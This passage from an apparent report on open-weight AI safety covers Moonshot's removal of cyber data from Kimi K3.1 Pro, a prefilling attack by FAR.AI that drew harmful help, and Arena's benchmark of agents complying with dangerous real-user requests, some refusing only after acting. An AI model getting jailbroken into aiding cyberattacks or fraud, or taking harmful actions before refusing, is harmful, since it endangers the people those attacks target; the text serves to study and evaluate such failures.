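A model's limited skill can reduce harm even when it doesn't refuse. The most severe result in ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. K3 achieved it in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable American models did so in an average of 20.

Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyber-related material from its training data and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general programming, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

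This approach suits open weights better than refusal training does. Someone who jailbreaks the model or removes its refusals can only extract what the model has already learned. To restore the missing skill, an attacker would have to collect suitable data and train the model further, as OpenAI did with its private copies of GPT-OSS.

The protection is probably incomplete, because general programming skill is also useful for hacking. About two weeks after Moonshot's announcement, FAR.AI's prefilling attack on K3.1 Pro obtained harmful help in every subject, including cyberattacks. This doesn't prove that Moonshot's effort failed, because a compliance rate doesn't show whether a skilled attacker would find the answers useful. An ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro, compared with K3's 32%, would be better evidence.

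The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have been limited in a similar way by accident. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would include few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is possible, but the evidence is weak because other Chinese models also trail American models in hacking, as K3 does, and the accusation may be wrong.

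### Real users' requests, with tools

A broader test of agents appeared in December 2026. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, picked 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations, according to 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). Arena ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models in an environment without internet access, and other models judged whether the agent had helped.

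On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often (3.6%), followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro (8.4%). MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied most often (44.2%). This range is further evidence that open-weight models have no typical level of refusal. K3.1 Pro's rate is well above the 0.3% that FAR.AI found for plain requests, perhaps because real users ask for less obviously harmful things than help with a chemical weapon, or because the model had tools to use.

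Repeating a request made compliance more likely. Over five runs, the models complied at least once with 28.8% of requests on average, and MiniMax did so with 68.3%. If each run had an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, MiniMax would have complied at least once with about 95% of requests. It evidently refused some kinds of request consistently and accepted others almost every time. Across all the models, compliance was higher for fraud requests (18.9%) than for cyberattack requests (11.6%).

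Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. Writing first may not make an agent safer, since an agent inclined to refuse would naturally start by saying so. In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused only after taking some action. R1 had a similar fault when its reasoning trace gave harmful details before a refusal, but an agent with access to a real account could do damage before refusing.

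Arena's results can't show whether the gap between open-weight and API-served agents has narrowed, because it tested no closed models. Another new comparison of agents included both, and the open-weight models did worst, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026). *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* had reached a similar conclusion, but from only one open-weight model. Arena plans to run the same test on closed models next, which would allow a comparison on identical requests.
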